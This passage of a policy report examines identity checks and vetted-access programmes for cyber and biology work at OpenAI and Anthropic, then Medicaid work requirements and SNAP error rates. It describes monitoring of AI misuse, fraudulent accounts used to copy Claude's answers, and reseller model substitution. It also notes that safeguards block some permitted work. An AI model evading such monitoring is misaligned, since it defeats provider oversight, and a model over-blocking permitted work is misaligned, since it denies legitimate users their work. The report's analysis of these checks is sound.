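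In August, five senators asked the administration for its criteria for restricting a model, its legal authority for cutting off foreigners inside the United States, and a way for companies to contest a decision (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked how the government would avoid shutting out foreign employees who pose no security risk, which is difficult without a way to identify those employees.

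## Identity checks and declared-use programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

When Commerce barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, OpenAI and Anthropic were both already asking some customers for identity documents. Both companies accept driving licences, which usually show who somebody is but not their citizenship, so the documents would have been of limited help in enforcing the ban. The checks mainly tie an account to a real person or a registered business. Customers who want help with risky work in cybersecurity or biology also have to explain what they do and what they want the model for.

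### Who has to show a document

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations that wanted its advanced models to submit a government-issued ID from a supported country, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The company has since split the process into a business check and an identity check, which it describes in *API Organization Verification*. The business check covers the organisation's legal name, address, activities or intended use and, if requested, its tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers and screen the applicant for risk. The identity check covers one person, who photographs a physical ID and may have to take a selfie. Some products require both checks, while advertisers need only the business check.

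OpenAI can ask ordinary users for ID too. In *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it says it does so occasionally to make sure people are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions.

Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Anthropic began checking the identities of some Claude users in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives only broad triggers for a request: an attempt to reach certain capabilities, "routine platform integrity checks", or other safety and compliance work. Publishing precise triggers would help people avoid setting them off, but without that detail, an honest user who gets a request can't tell whether Anthropic suspects something.

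The user needs a physical photo ID and a phone camera. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how the images are used and how long Persona keeps them. Its staff can open the records on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic's page doesn't give a retention period, and OpenAI's verification page doesn't cover who stores the documents or for how long.

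Anthropic added data from identity checks to its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. The data includes facial geometry, the measurements that software uses to compare two pictures of a face. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes also cover age checks and apply only to consumer accounts. Business customers have separate contracts, though Anthropic can also ask them for documents. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* calls the update the policy's most substantive revision since September 2025.

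One of the founders of Tarn Imaging, the fictional X-ray start-up, could probably pass OpenAI's or Anthropic's check with a passport and a company number. Neither company's published list of what to prepare mentions beneficial owners, so Tarn's secretive venture fund might never come up. This omission is surprising for Anthropic, because its terms have barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned from places it doesn't serve, such as China, since September 2025. Anthropic could use the company number to look up some owners, but not the investors behind a private fund.

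### What happens after a failed check

A customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps any access they already had but can't use the product or model that required the check. OpenAI says that its staff can't override a result and that it won't give further details of a decision. The applicant can retry or appeal only if the notice offers that option. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so someone who runs two small companies can't personally verify both.

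Anthropic allows several attempts at identity verification and then offers a form to request a staff review. Someone who loses an account after verification can appeal to its Safeguards team. On paper, this is the better arrangement for an honest user with a damaged passport, although Anthropic doesn't promise a reply within a set time.

A few customers have described verification failures on OpenAI's community forum. One, posting as ryanlldridge, was rejected after submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, and could not start again. In the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user described losing access to OpenAI's security programme through a technical fault, after being approved for over a month. OpenAI asked for a new verification, which came back as ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't restore the old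 result. The rule against manual overrides therefore applied even though, by the user's account, OpenAI's own system had caused the problem. Both reports come from the users themselves and don't show how common such failures are.

### Declaring a purpose to do security work

Security teams often prove a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it, and attackers need the same code. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore block much of this work by default and relax the blocks for customers they have vetted.

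The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. It doesn't specify what evidence a company should ask for or how a refused customer can appeal, so each company has designed its own process.

By December 2026, the levels of access in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and in OpenAI's Daybreak programme were as follows:

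| Level | Who can apply | Main work it opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
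| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, with access to specialised cyber models |

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan. It also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours well-known companies. Approval for Blue doesn't relax the safeguards on every model. Customers need Red to have them relaxed on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example.

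The application terms make the declaration a contractual promise. A customer must tell OpenAI in writing if any answer stops being accurate. A false answer or an unreported change is a material breach, which allows OpenAI to suspend access without a refund. The customer must also cover third parties' claims arising from prohibited use of its account, and the usual cap on its liability does not apply. These terms are much stronger than India's rule, which puts no duty on the customer. They are also fair to honest customers whose plans change, as long as they report the change.

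#### What counts as evidence

Anthropic's requirements increase with the level. For Defense Access, an applicant verifies its identity, describes its security work and, if it is an organisation, attests to basic security controls. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant already does this kind of work:

- A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation, or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability.
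- A smaller firm without such proof needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, work order or client reference.
- A company's own testing team needs proof of a wider security programme, such as an audit certificate, and evidence of the team's skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

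Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Accreditations and vulnerability credits are third-party records of an applicant's past work, which makes them better evidence than the applicant's own statement on a form. An established testing firm also has a reputation to lose and a clear reason to want the model. But these records don't prove that the owner of the next system has agreed to a test. They also favour established firms. Three excellent testers who founded a firm six months ago would fail the requirements for smaller firms and would need something like a vulnerability credit in the firm's own name.

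Anthropic can also refuse applicants who have told the truth. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. A firm might therefore fail because of its country or its clients, and better documents wouldn't help.

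The company aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though Red Team Access decisions were delayed in December because of demand. Specialized Access has no target decision time. A refused applicant keeps access to the generally available models and any lower level it qualified for, and can reapply after seven days.

#### How many people get in

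OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations. Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model in June 2026, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it refused, how many of those it later accepted, or how often approved customers turned out to have lied. Without the number of refusals, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI accepted 2,000 applicants out of 2,100 or out of 20,000. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards still block some permitted work at every level, but doesn't say how often this happens to approved customers.

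### Biology

OpenAI has a separate application for life-science organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission", which tests whether the stated purpose is plausible for that organisation. A cancer institute that wants to analyse tumour genes would pass easily, while an advertising agency asking about viruses would have to explain its interest. The test can't distinguish an applicant who plans to do the stated research from a colleague at the same institute who gives the same purpose but plans something else.

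OpenAI relies on the applicant's institution to watch for misuse. The institution must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access, and it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. A university is probably better placed than OpenAI to notice that a researcher's questions have nothing to do with the lab's work, but this arrangement offers little to a capable scientist who has no institution.

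OpenAI limited its earlier programme for less restricted models to select institutions with service agreements. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says it looks at an institution's biosafety and security controls, and concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

Anthropic is stricter with people it hasn't vetted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, Opus 5, and so isn't yet usable for professional biology research. In *Expanding support for scientists*, the company says it has enrolled the first participants in an access programme it is setting up with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* names a Life Sciences Verification Program as the way to apply. Until toxicologists are verified,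 the safeguard handles their drug-safety questions the same way it handles questions from someone planning a poisoning.

### Comparing the declaration with the prompts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a procedure for comparing an applicant's answers on the form with its later requests to the model. Both describe automated systems that look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks.

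Honest work by a testing firm produces the same signs. Suppose a firm with Red Team Access asks Claude for help breaking into a hospital's network. The break-in is a crime unless the hospital hired the firm, but the prompts could be identical either way, and Anthropic hasn't seen the contract. A reviewer could ask for it after an alert, but couldn't reasonably do so for every test.

The companies limit what each approval unlocks. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified testing firm that starts asking about pathogens is still subject to the same biology filters as any other customer. An administrator assigns the access to particular staff or projects. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it. These limits keep a customer roughly within its declared field without anyone having to read its prompts.

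#### Thirty days of logs

Comparing a customer's declared use with its actual use depends on stored prompts. Anthropic keeps prompts to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, then deletes the data unless its automated system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Staff can't read the prompts by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in controlled cases, such as when the system has flagged it, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

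The 30-day rule conflicted with zero-retention contracts, which banks, law firms and health companies often need to meet their duties of confidentiality. At first, organisations with zero retention weren't eligible for the cyber programme, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* later suggested that API customers set up a separate workspace with retention turned on, which would help only if they could keep confidential material out of that workspace.

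Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. The system was still not generally available in December. In the meantime, some organisations have a temporary exemption that lets them use Fable, and in some cases the cyber programme, with zero retention. Filters still check each request, but Anthropic can't later connect a series of requests.

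Sending the alert to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen an employee's login, since the company will want to stop the thief. It makes much less sense when the company lied on its application, because the alert then goes to the company that is deceiving the provider. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing handles this case better, since OpenAI also receives a limited alert and can cut the customer off. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the underlying content, but a law firm may have no right to share it, in which case it can't produce the evidence to clear itself. OpenAI requires Private Safety Processing for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised security models, with zero retention.

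#### Models on Amazon's and Google's clouds

When a customer uses Claude through another company's cloud, Anthropic may hold the declaration while the cloud company holds the billing records and logs. To link the declaration to the cloud account, the customer applies through Anthropic's portal and then runs a command in the account to prove control of it. Anthropic can then attach the approval to that account number.

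Logs are harder to join between Anthropic and the cloud providers. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer in the cyber programme has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated alerts, which the programme normally requires, so Anthropic accepts only Bedrock customers who are exempt from data retention. As a result, the only customers who can use these sensitive abilities on Bedrock are those whose prompts Anthropic's reviewers can't read.

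In a September 2026 study, Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of hosted models in general, and found that the technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. This finding applies only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. None of the 20 was adequate against a state-level actor running the model itself. The ratings were mostly Ansari's own judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

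A log may therefore exist without anyone being able to use it to verify a declaration. Ansari also points out that monitoring each request intrudes on privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. A training run reveals little about any one person, while a month of someone's prompts may reveal their illnesses, finances and unfinished work.

### Fraudulent accounts and hidden customers

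In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed the accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and said the companies had used Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It warned that models copied this way may keep dangerous abilities but lose the safeguards.

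The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy honest user could easily match. The campaigns would have been hard to find by looking at one account at a time, which is probably the best argument for keeping logs long enough to compare accounts. After discovering the campaigns, Anthropic tightened its verification of educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. Two months after the disclosure, it began asking some users for documents. A check that ties each account to a different living person would make 24,000 accounts far more expensive to create, but only if Anthropic applied it to those accounts.

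Resellers raise a different problem, because one genuine account can serve thousands of people whom the provider has never checked. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such services supply the model they advertise. The method collects obscure factual questions that a model answers consistently, including some that it consistently gets wrong, and puts the same questions to the reseller's service. In controlled tests, it detected all 155 substitutions that a reseller might profit from and wrongly flagged none of the 16 trials with the genuine model.

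Fang and colleagues tested 28 real reseller connections on six platforms and found that 7 gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. At the 5 percent significance level they used, chance should produce at most one or two such results if all 28 connections served the advertised model. The audit didn't measure how many customers the resellers had or whether they checked anyone's identity, but a reseller that misleads customers about the product is unlikely to be a reliable source of information about them.

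Both companies restrict resale in their security programmes. OpenAI forbids customers to pass Daybreak access on to outsiders. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes approved partners that use the models to serve their own clients, with safeguards that can include logging and human oversight, but don't give those clients access to the model. Anthropic similarly lets approved firms sell a managed service in which clients receive only finished work. Anthropic reviews each service, but its published requirements don't include a list of clients, so it relies on the firm to know who they are.

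Anthropic has a more direct solution for coding tools and other products that run on Claude. The product's customer follows a link, signs in to Anthropic's own portal and applies there, so Anthropic has a verified identity for the final customer even though the traffic comes through another company. This would be hard to impose on every user of every app, but the effort seems reasonable to ask of someone who wants to write exploits.

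### The privacy objection

Many Claude users disliked the new checks. Biometric Update quotes an AI-generated summary of a Reddit thread, which described the community as "overwhelmingly against" the July privacy policy. Commenters on such threads are not a representative sample, but some of their concerns are specific. Founders Fund, the investment firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, is an investor in both Persona and Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* also reports that about 2,500 files linked to Persona had been accessible on a US government-authorised server, though it isn't clear how sensitive they were.

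Anthropic replies that it collects only what it needs to verify someone, doesn't train models on the data, and shares it only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires. An Anthropic representative, Shihipar, told critics that the policy had nothing to do with the release of Fable or Mythos. The shared investor is weak evidence, since owning part of two companies doesn't give a fund access to their customers' passports. The exception for legal demands deserves more attention, because a government that wanted to know who had asked Claude about something could seek both the conversation and the account holder's verified identity. Anthropic's promises about marketing and training wouldn't prevent that.

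An Illinois law on biometric data gives users some protection. A company that measures people's faces without proper consent can owe between $1,000 and $5,000 each time, as The Next Web notes. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under the law. But the law mainly punishes companies for failing to get consent, and a user who needs a particular model for work may feel unable to refuse.

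Theft is a more concrete danger. In September 2026, someone on a cybercrime forum advertised more than 170 million identity documents that media reports linked to IDScan.net, an identity-checking company. According to Arlazarov's *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, IDScan.net confirmed that an outsider may have accessed or copied some customer information from its cloud accounts. The company's statement doesn't confirm the advertised figure. IDScan.net held well-known security certificates, so a customer checking its credentials would have found nothing alarming.

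Arlazarov also describes a breach at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in which insiders appear to have photographed customers' passports and driving licences for money. Encryption, which Anthropic cites among its protections, does little against an employee who has permission to open the files. Victims can replace a stolen passport, with some trouble and expense, but they can't replace the face shown in it. Large thefts also weaken later identity checks, because they give criminals genuine documents to work from.

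Arlazarov proposes doing the whole check on the customer's own device, so that no company ever receives the images. Arlazarov runs OCR Studio, a rival identity-checking company, and has an interest in the argument, but the principle is sound, because images can't be stolen from a company that never had them. However, if the software wrongly rejected someone who then appealed, Persona would have no image for Anthropic's staff to look at. Persona could instead delete the images of people who pass as soon as the check is complete, and keep those of people who fail only until the appeal deadline.

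## Monthly work reports in Medicaid

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the number of honest applicants its checks turn away. Researchers know much more about such errors in benefit programmes, where people have had to declare their circumstances for decades. One well-studied case is Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The states run it under federal rules and share the cost with the federal government.

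### Arkansas in 2018

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to make some Medicaid members meet a work requirement to keep their insurance. The rule applied to people aged 30 to 49 and required 80 hours a month of employment, job searching, job training or community service. Pregnant women, full-time students, carers, people with disabilities and people in treatment for substance abuse could claim an exemption. Members had to report their hours or their exemption every month on a state website, and they could not report by telephone until December.

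The state first checked its existing records on employment and disability, which freed two thirds of members from reporting, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019). Anyone else who went three months in a year without enough hours, or without reporting them, lost coverage and couldn't re-enrol until the next calendar year.

By early 2019 about 18,000 people had lost their insurance, most of whom had never filed a report. A federal judge halted the programme in March 2019, ruling that it didn't serve Medicaid's main purpose. An appeals court agreed in 2020, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States’ Experiences Confirm Harmful Effects of Medicaid Work Requirements*.

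### What two surveys found

The state's count doesn't show how many of the 18,000 had been working. To investigate this, Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed 3,004 low-income US citizens aged 19 to 64 by telephone in November and December 2018. About half lived in Arkansas and the rest in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. The researchers compared the answers with those of 2,951 people from the same states two years earlier.

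None of the other three states had a work requirement in force. In Arkansas, the rule didn't yet apply to people under 30 or over 49, which gave the researchers a second comparison. The table shows the percentage of each group with Medicaid or a plan from the public insurance marketplace. The researchers combined the two because Arkansas used Medicaid money to buy marketplace plans for many members.

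| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 70.5 | 63.7 | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8 | 55.7 | +3.9 |
| Other states, aged 30–49 | 59.0 | 60.4 | +1.4 |
| Other states, other ages | 46.2 | 44.9 | −1.3 |

Arkansans aged 30 to 49 did 10.7 points worse on coverage than other Arkansans, while the same age group in the comparison states did 2.7 points better than other ages. The difference is a loss of 13.4 points, or 13.2 after Sommers and colleagues adjusted for education, marital status and similar factors. This method removes the effect of anything that changed coverage across all of Arkansas, or for that age group in every state.

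The estimate is imprecise. Only 14 percent of the people contacted completed the survey, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 23.3 points. But state records support it, showing that Arkansas had removed nearly 17,000 people by December, about 12 percent of the roughly 140,000 low-income Arkansans in the age group. The share with no insurance, estimated by the same method, rose by 7.1 points, so many of those people hadn't found other coverage.

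Employment didn't rise. The share of the target group working at least 20 hours a week fell from 42.4 to 38.9 percent, and it fell by similar amounts elsewhere. The estimated effect on having any job was a drop of 1.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval included a gain of 6.5 points.

A year later, after the court had stopped the rule, the group surveyed another 2,706 people. Sommers, Chen and colleagues reported in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020) that most of the lost coverage had returned and that employment still hadn't risen. The recovery is good evidence that the rule caused the losses, since a decline with another cause would probably have continued after the ruling.

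Regaining insurance didn't undo the harm to people while they were uninsured. Of 117 Arkansans in the age group who had lost coverage at some point in the previous year, 56 percent had delayed care because of the cost and 64 percent had delayed taking medicines. Some of them would have lost coverage even without the rule, though, because people leave Medicaid for many reasons.

### Failing to work or failing to report

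In the 2018 survey, 3.9 percent of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 neither met the requirement nor qualified for an exemption. That is about 5,500 of the 140,000, including some who weren't in Medicaid. Even if the state removed all of them, at least 12,500 of the 18,000 people who lost coverage, or about 70 percent, had met the requirement or should have been exempt. Failure to work could explain all 18,000 losses only if about 13 percent of the group had fallen short, more than three times the share the survey found.

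The 3.9 percent figure is probably too low. About 43 percent of the group qualified because they described themselves as disabled, and the state might not have agreed in every case. Another 14 percent qualified through activities such as studying, caring for someone or looking for work, and the survey doesn't seem to have measured whether these filled 80 hours a month. People may also exaggerate how much they work when their insurance depends on it. Even so, most of the people Arkansas removed had never sent the state a report, so it had no evidence that they fell short of the required hours.

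Many of them may not have known that they had to report. A third of the members in the age group had heard nothing about the rule, and 44 percent of the wider target group weren't sure whether it applied to them. Only about half of the people whom the state had told to report did so regularly. The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that they believed they weren't meeting the requirement. Only 22 people gave this reason, and their other answers suggest that all of them did meet it.

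The website made reporting harder. About a third of those who didn't report said they had no internet access. In the later survey, only 11 percent of Arkansans preferred to report through a website on a computer, while 33 percent preferred a smartphone and 28 percent a telephone call. The state's letters may also have failed to reach people. Of 110 people who had dropped out of Medicaid, 36 percent had changed their address or telephone number within the year, and fewer than half of those had told the Medicaid office.

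Arkansas and the federal government spent an estimated $26.1 million on the programme, or about $1,450 for each person removed.

### The case for the requirement

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, approved the Arkansas programme and still defends the policy. In *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), CMS argues that steady work brings income and better health, and that work or volunteering can relieve isolation. It accepts that healthy people also find it easier to hold a job. The link between work and health therefore doesn't show that a work requirement would improve anyone's health. Sommers and colleagues report that studies of older requirements in cash and food programmes found modest, short-lived gains in employment and no gains in income.

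Defenders also cite fairness and cost. Niasse (2026), in *US agency announces interim guidance on Medicaid work requirements*, reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, says these adults crowd out the people Medicaid was designed for. The adults whom states added under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 accounted for about $200 billion of the nearly $1 trillion Medicaid spent in 2025. Someone who accepts this argument could reasonably want to remove people who choose not to work, but it gives no reason to remove people who work and haven't filled in a form.

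Seema Verma, who ran CMS at the time, objected to the early evidence from Arkansas, warning against drawing "rash conclusions after only a few months of data", as quoted in Community Catalyst's *Study Confirms Work Reporting Requirements in Arkansas Don’t Work*. Administration officials also suggested that many of those who lost coverage had found jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arkansas’ Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment* (2019).

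The second survey largely answers the point about jobs. Of the 117 people who had lost coverage, 56 percent were back on Medicaid or a marketplace plan, 26 percent had no insurance and only 8 percent had insurance from an employer. Verma's objection is harder to dismiss, because the rule ran for less than a year and the later survey couldn't show how a permanent requirement would affect employment. But running the rule for longer wouldn't have justified removing people who were already working.

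### Georgia's test before enrolment

Georgia's Pathways to Coverage programme has required proof of work from new applicants since July 2023. They must show that they spent 80 hours working, studying or volunteering in the month before they apply, according to The Blackshear Times' *Report finds Medicaid had high overhead*. Arkansas could count the people it removed, but Georgians who can't produce the proof are never enrolled, so they don't appear in any count of removals.

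Georgia had projected that Pathways would have 25,000 members in its first year, according to Capitol Beat's *Georgia's version of Medicaid had high overhead, federal report finds* (2025). The program had about 4,300 members after a year and 7,463 in May 2025. WABE's *Federal watchdog report on Georgia's Medicaid program raises concerns about administrative costs* gives an estimate of 246,365 Georgians who could be eligible for Pathways or ordinary Medicaid.

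The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Medicaid Demonstrations* that administration in Georgia cost $54.2 million between October 2020 and March 2025, of which the federal government paid $47.4 million. Georgia spent $26.2 million on health care over roughly the same period. About two thirds of the money therefore went on administration, and much of the administrative spending went to contractors who rebuilt the state's system for deciding who is eligible.

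Dividing the administrative cost by the May 2025 membership gives about $7,300 a person. That overstates the cost of each enrolment because it leaves out people who had joined and left, and GAO couldn't get a count of everyone who had ever enrolled. Much of the money also went to setting up the system. Administration's share of spending fell from 96.5 percent in fiscal year 2023 to 58.8 percent in 2024.

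State officials blame the low enrolment on a two-year delay to the launch. They had earlier told ProPublica and a partner newsroom that they never designed Pathways to maximise enrolment. According to WSB-TV, GAO reported that low enrolment wasn't caused by members failing to meet the monthly requirement. That suggests people weren't getting into the programme, rather than losing coverage once enrolled, but the published figures don't separate Georgians who weren't working from those who were working but couldn't prove it.

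### The national requirement

Congress extended the idea to the whole country in the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The requirement will apply from 1 January 2027 to most of the roughly 20 million adults who have Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act's expansion. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) summarises the terms. People aged 19 to 64 must do 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or study at least half-time. Those exempt include pregnant women, parents of children under 14, people with disabilities and people who are "medically frail".

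A monthly income of $580 also meets the requirement. This is the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so someone who earns $15 an hour qualifies after 39 hours. Income is also easier to check than hours, because payroll records usually show earnings even when they don't show hours.

Under the national rule, states must check whether people meet the work requirement when they apply and when they renew, which for most will be every six months. A state can ask for as little as one qualifying month between renewals. It can also choose to check more often, but the rule doesn't require monthly reports.

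#### What states must look up for themselves

Under CMS's 2026 rule, a state must try to determine from existing data whether a person qualifies before it asks them anything. It has to use payroll data, records from food and cash assistance programmes, enrolment data from state colleges, and a year of medical claims. If a member who used to qualify through work no longer appears in the wage data, the state must check whether they now qualify in some other way, such as by studying, before it sends them a form.

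If the state still can't tell, it sends a notice and the person has 30 days to respond. Until the end of 2027, states may accept a person's own statement. From 2028 they must generally ask for documents, such as payslips or class schedules, where people can reasonably get them.

Some people who qualify are unlikely to have any document to prove it. CMS gives the example of someone who looks after disabled parents at home. States have to accept other information in such cases, but each state decides what is enough.

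Medical frailty has caused the most trouble. The rule required that a condition "significantly impair" a person's ability to comply. Georgetown CCF's *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026) criticises this requirement as an addition to the law that will create a lot of manual paperwork. A medical claim can show that someone has cancer but not whether they are well enough to work. In October a federal court in Boston barred CMS from enforcing this part of the rule, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule*.

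### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska began enforcing the requirement on 1 May 2026, eight months ahead of the deadline. TechTarget's *Neb. Medicaid work requirements yield 7% coverage losses* reports that the health-policy group KFF analyzed 4,089 new applications and 7,280 renewals from the first four months. Of the people renewing, 34 percent met the requirement, 57 percent were exempt and 7 percent lost coverage. The state turned down 14 percent of new applicants.

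The 7 percent came to 533 people. Only 43 of them, about 0.6 percent of the people up for renewal, lost coverage because they didn't meet the work requirement. Nearly all the rest lost it because they didn't complete the paperwork. Some of them may have ignored the letter because they knew they didn't qualify. Arkansas's experience suggests that others did qualify but didn't know it or never saw the letter.

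Nebraska used databases to settle about eight in ten cases, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*. The state also accepts a signed statement where it has no data. These conditions are fairly generous, and coverage losses could grow when states have to ask for documents in 2028.

A spokesman for the state health department called the launch "very successful" and pointed out that 93 percent of existing members had kept their coverage. But KFF Health News' *Nebraska Rushed Medicaid Work Rules* describes Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old with kidney cancer, who said he had to cancel a scan and delay an appointment after learning that he had lost his insurance for not working. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) quotes an eligibility worker who said that staff "just sometimes don't know what we're doing" and blamed poor training and software that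 wasn't ready.

CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects that between 4.9 and 10.1 million people will lose coverage in 2028. Both estimates came before 13 November, when CMS offered states a delay. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, plan to repeal the requirement, but Trump could veto the repeal.

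States have until 11 December to decide whether to accept the delay. Those that accept will carry out the checks from January but won't refuse or remove anyone solely for failing the work requirement until July. They could use the time to contact a sample of the people they would have removed and find out how many had been working, which Nebraska's figures don't show.

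## Error measurement and sample checks in US food programmes

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helped about 36 million Americans buy food in mid-2026, reinvestigates a sample of its decisions every month. Schools check a small sample of the families who apply for free meals, and in the early 2000s researchers interviewed many of those families to find errors in the checks.

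### How SNAP measures error

States run SNAP under rules set by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Each month, every state draws a random sample of the households receiving benefits. A reviewer recalculates each sampled household's benefit from scratch, usually by interviewing someone in the household and checking the income against payslips or with an employer. The reviewer then compares the result with what the household received that month (American Public Human Services Association, *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate*, 2026).

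States review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year, and USDA re-reviews about half of them, according to FOX 5 NY's *FY25 state payment error rates for SNAP benefits*. USDA uses both sets of findings to estimate each state's official error rate. The second review matters because a state that finds many errors makes itself look bad. In USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025), New Jersey's own reviewers put its error rate at 29.1 percent, while the official rate was 35.7 percent. The national gap was much smaller, with state reviewers finding a rate of 11.02 percent and the official rate at 11.68 percent. USDA published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because it and its inspector general had found problems with data quality.

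The formula is:

Payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

USDA ignores small errors. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, it left out any error of $57 a month or less. Suppose a state has three households, each entitled to $300:

| Household | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Error counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $300 | $400 | $100 |
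| B | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| C | $300 | $330 | $0 |
| Total | $900 | $930 | $200 |

The error rate is 200 ÷ 930, or 21.5 percent, even though the state spent only $30 more than it should have. Household A's extra $100 doesn't cancel out the $100 that household B went without, which seems right because overpaying A doesn't help B buy food.

AEI's *How Fixing SNAP's Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* (2026) points out that an overpayment increases the total that the state divides by, while an underpayment reduces it. If A, which was overpaid, were the only household in the state, the rate would be 25 percent, but if B, which was underpaid, were the only one, it would be 50 percent. Dividing by the benefits due would give 33 percent in both cases, and would have raised the states' 2025 rates by 0.92 percentage points on average.

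The tolerance probably has a larger effect. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group that wants stricter checks, cites a federal audit of 2013 data that found errors below the tolerance threshold made up 38 percent of misspent dollars.

### The latest rates and who caused the errors

USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion. The rate had been 10.93 percent the year before. FOX6's *SNAP* gives the split for 2024, and Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, give it for 2025:

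| Fiscal year | Overpayments (%) | Underpayments (%) | Total (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 6.18 | 1.18 | 7.36 |
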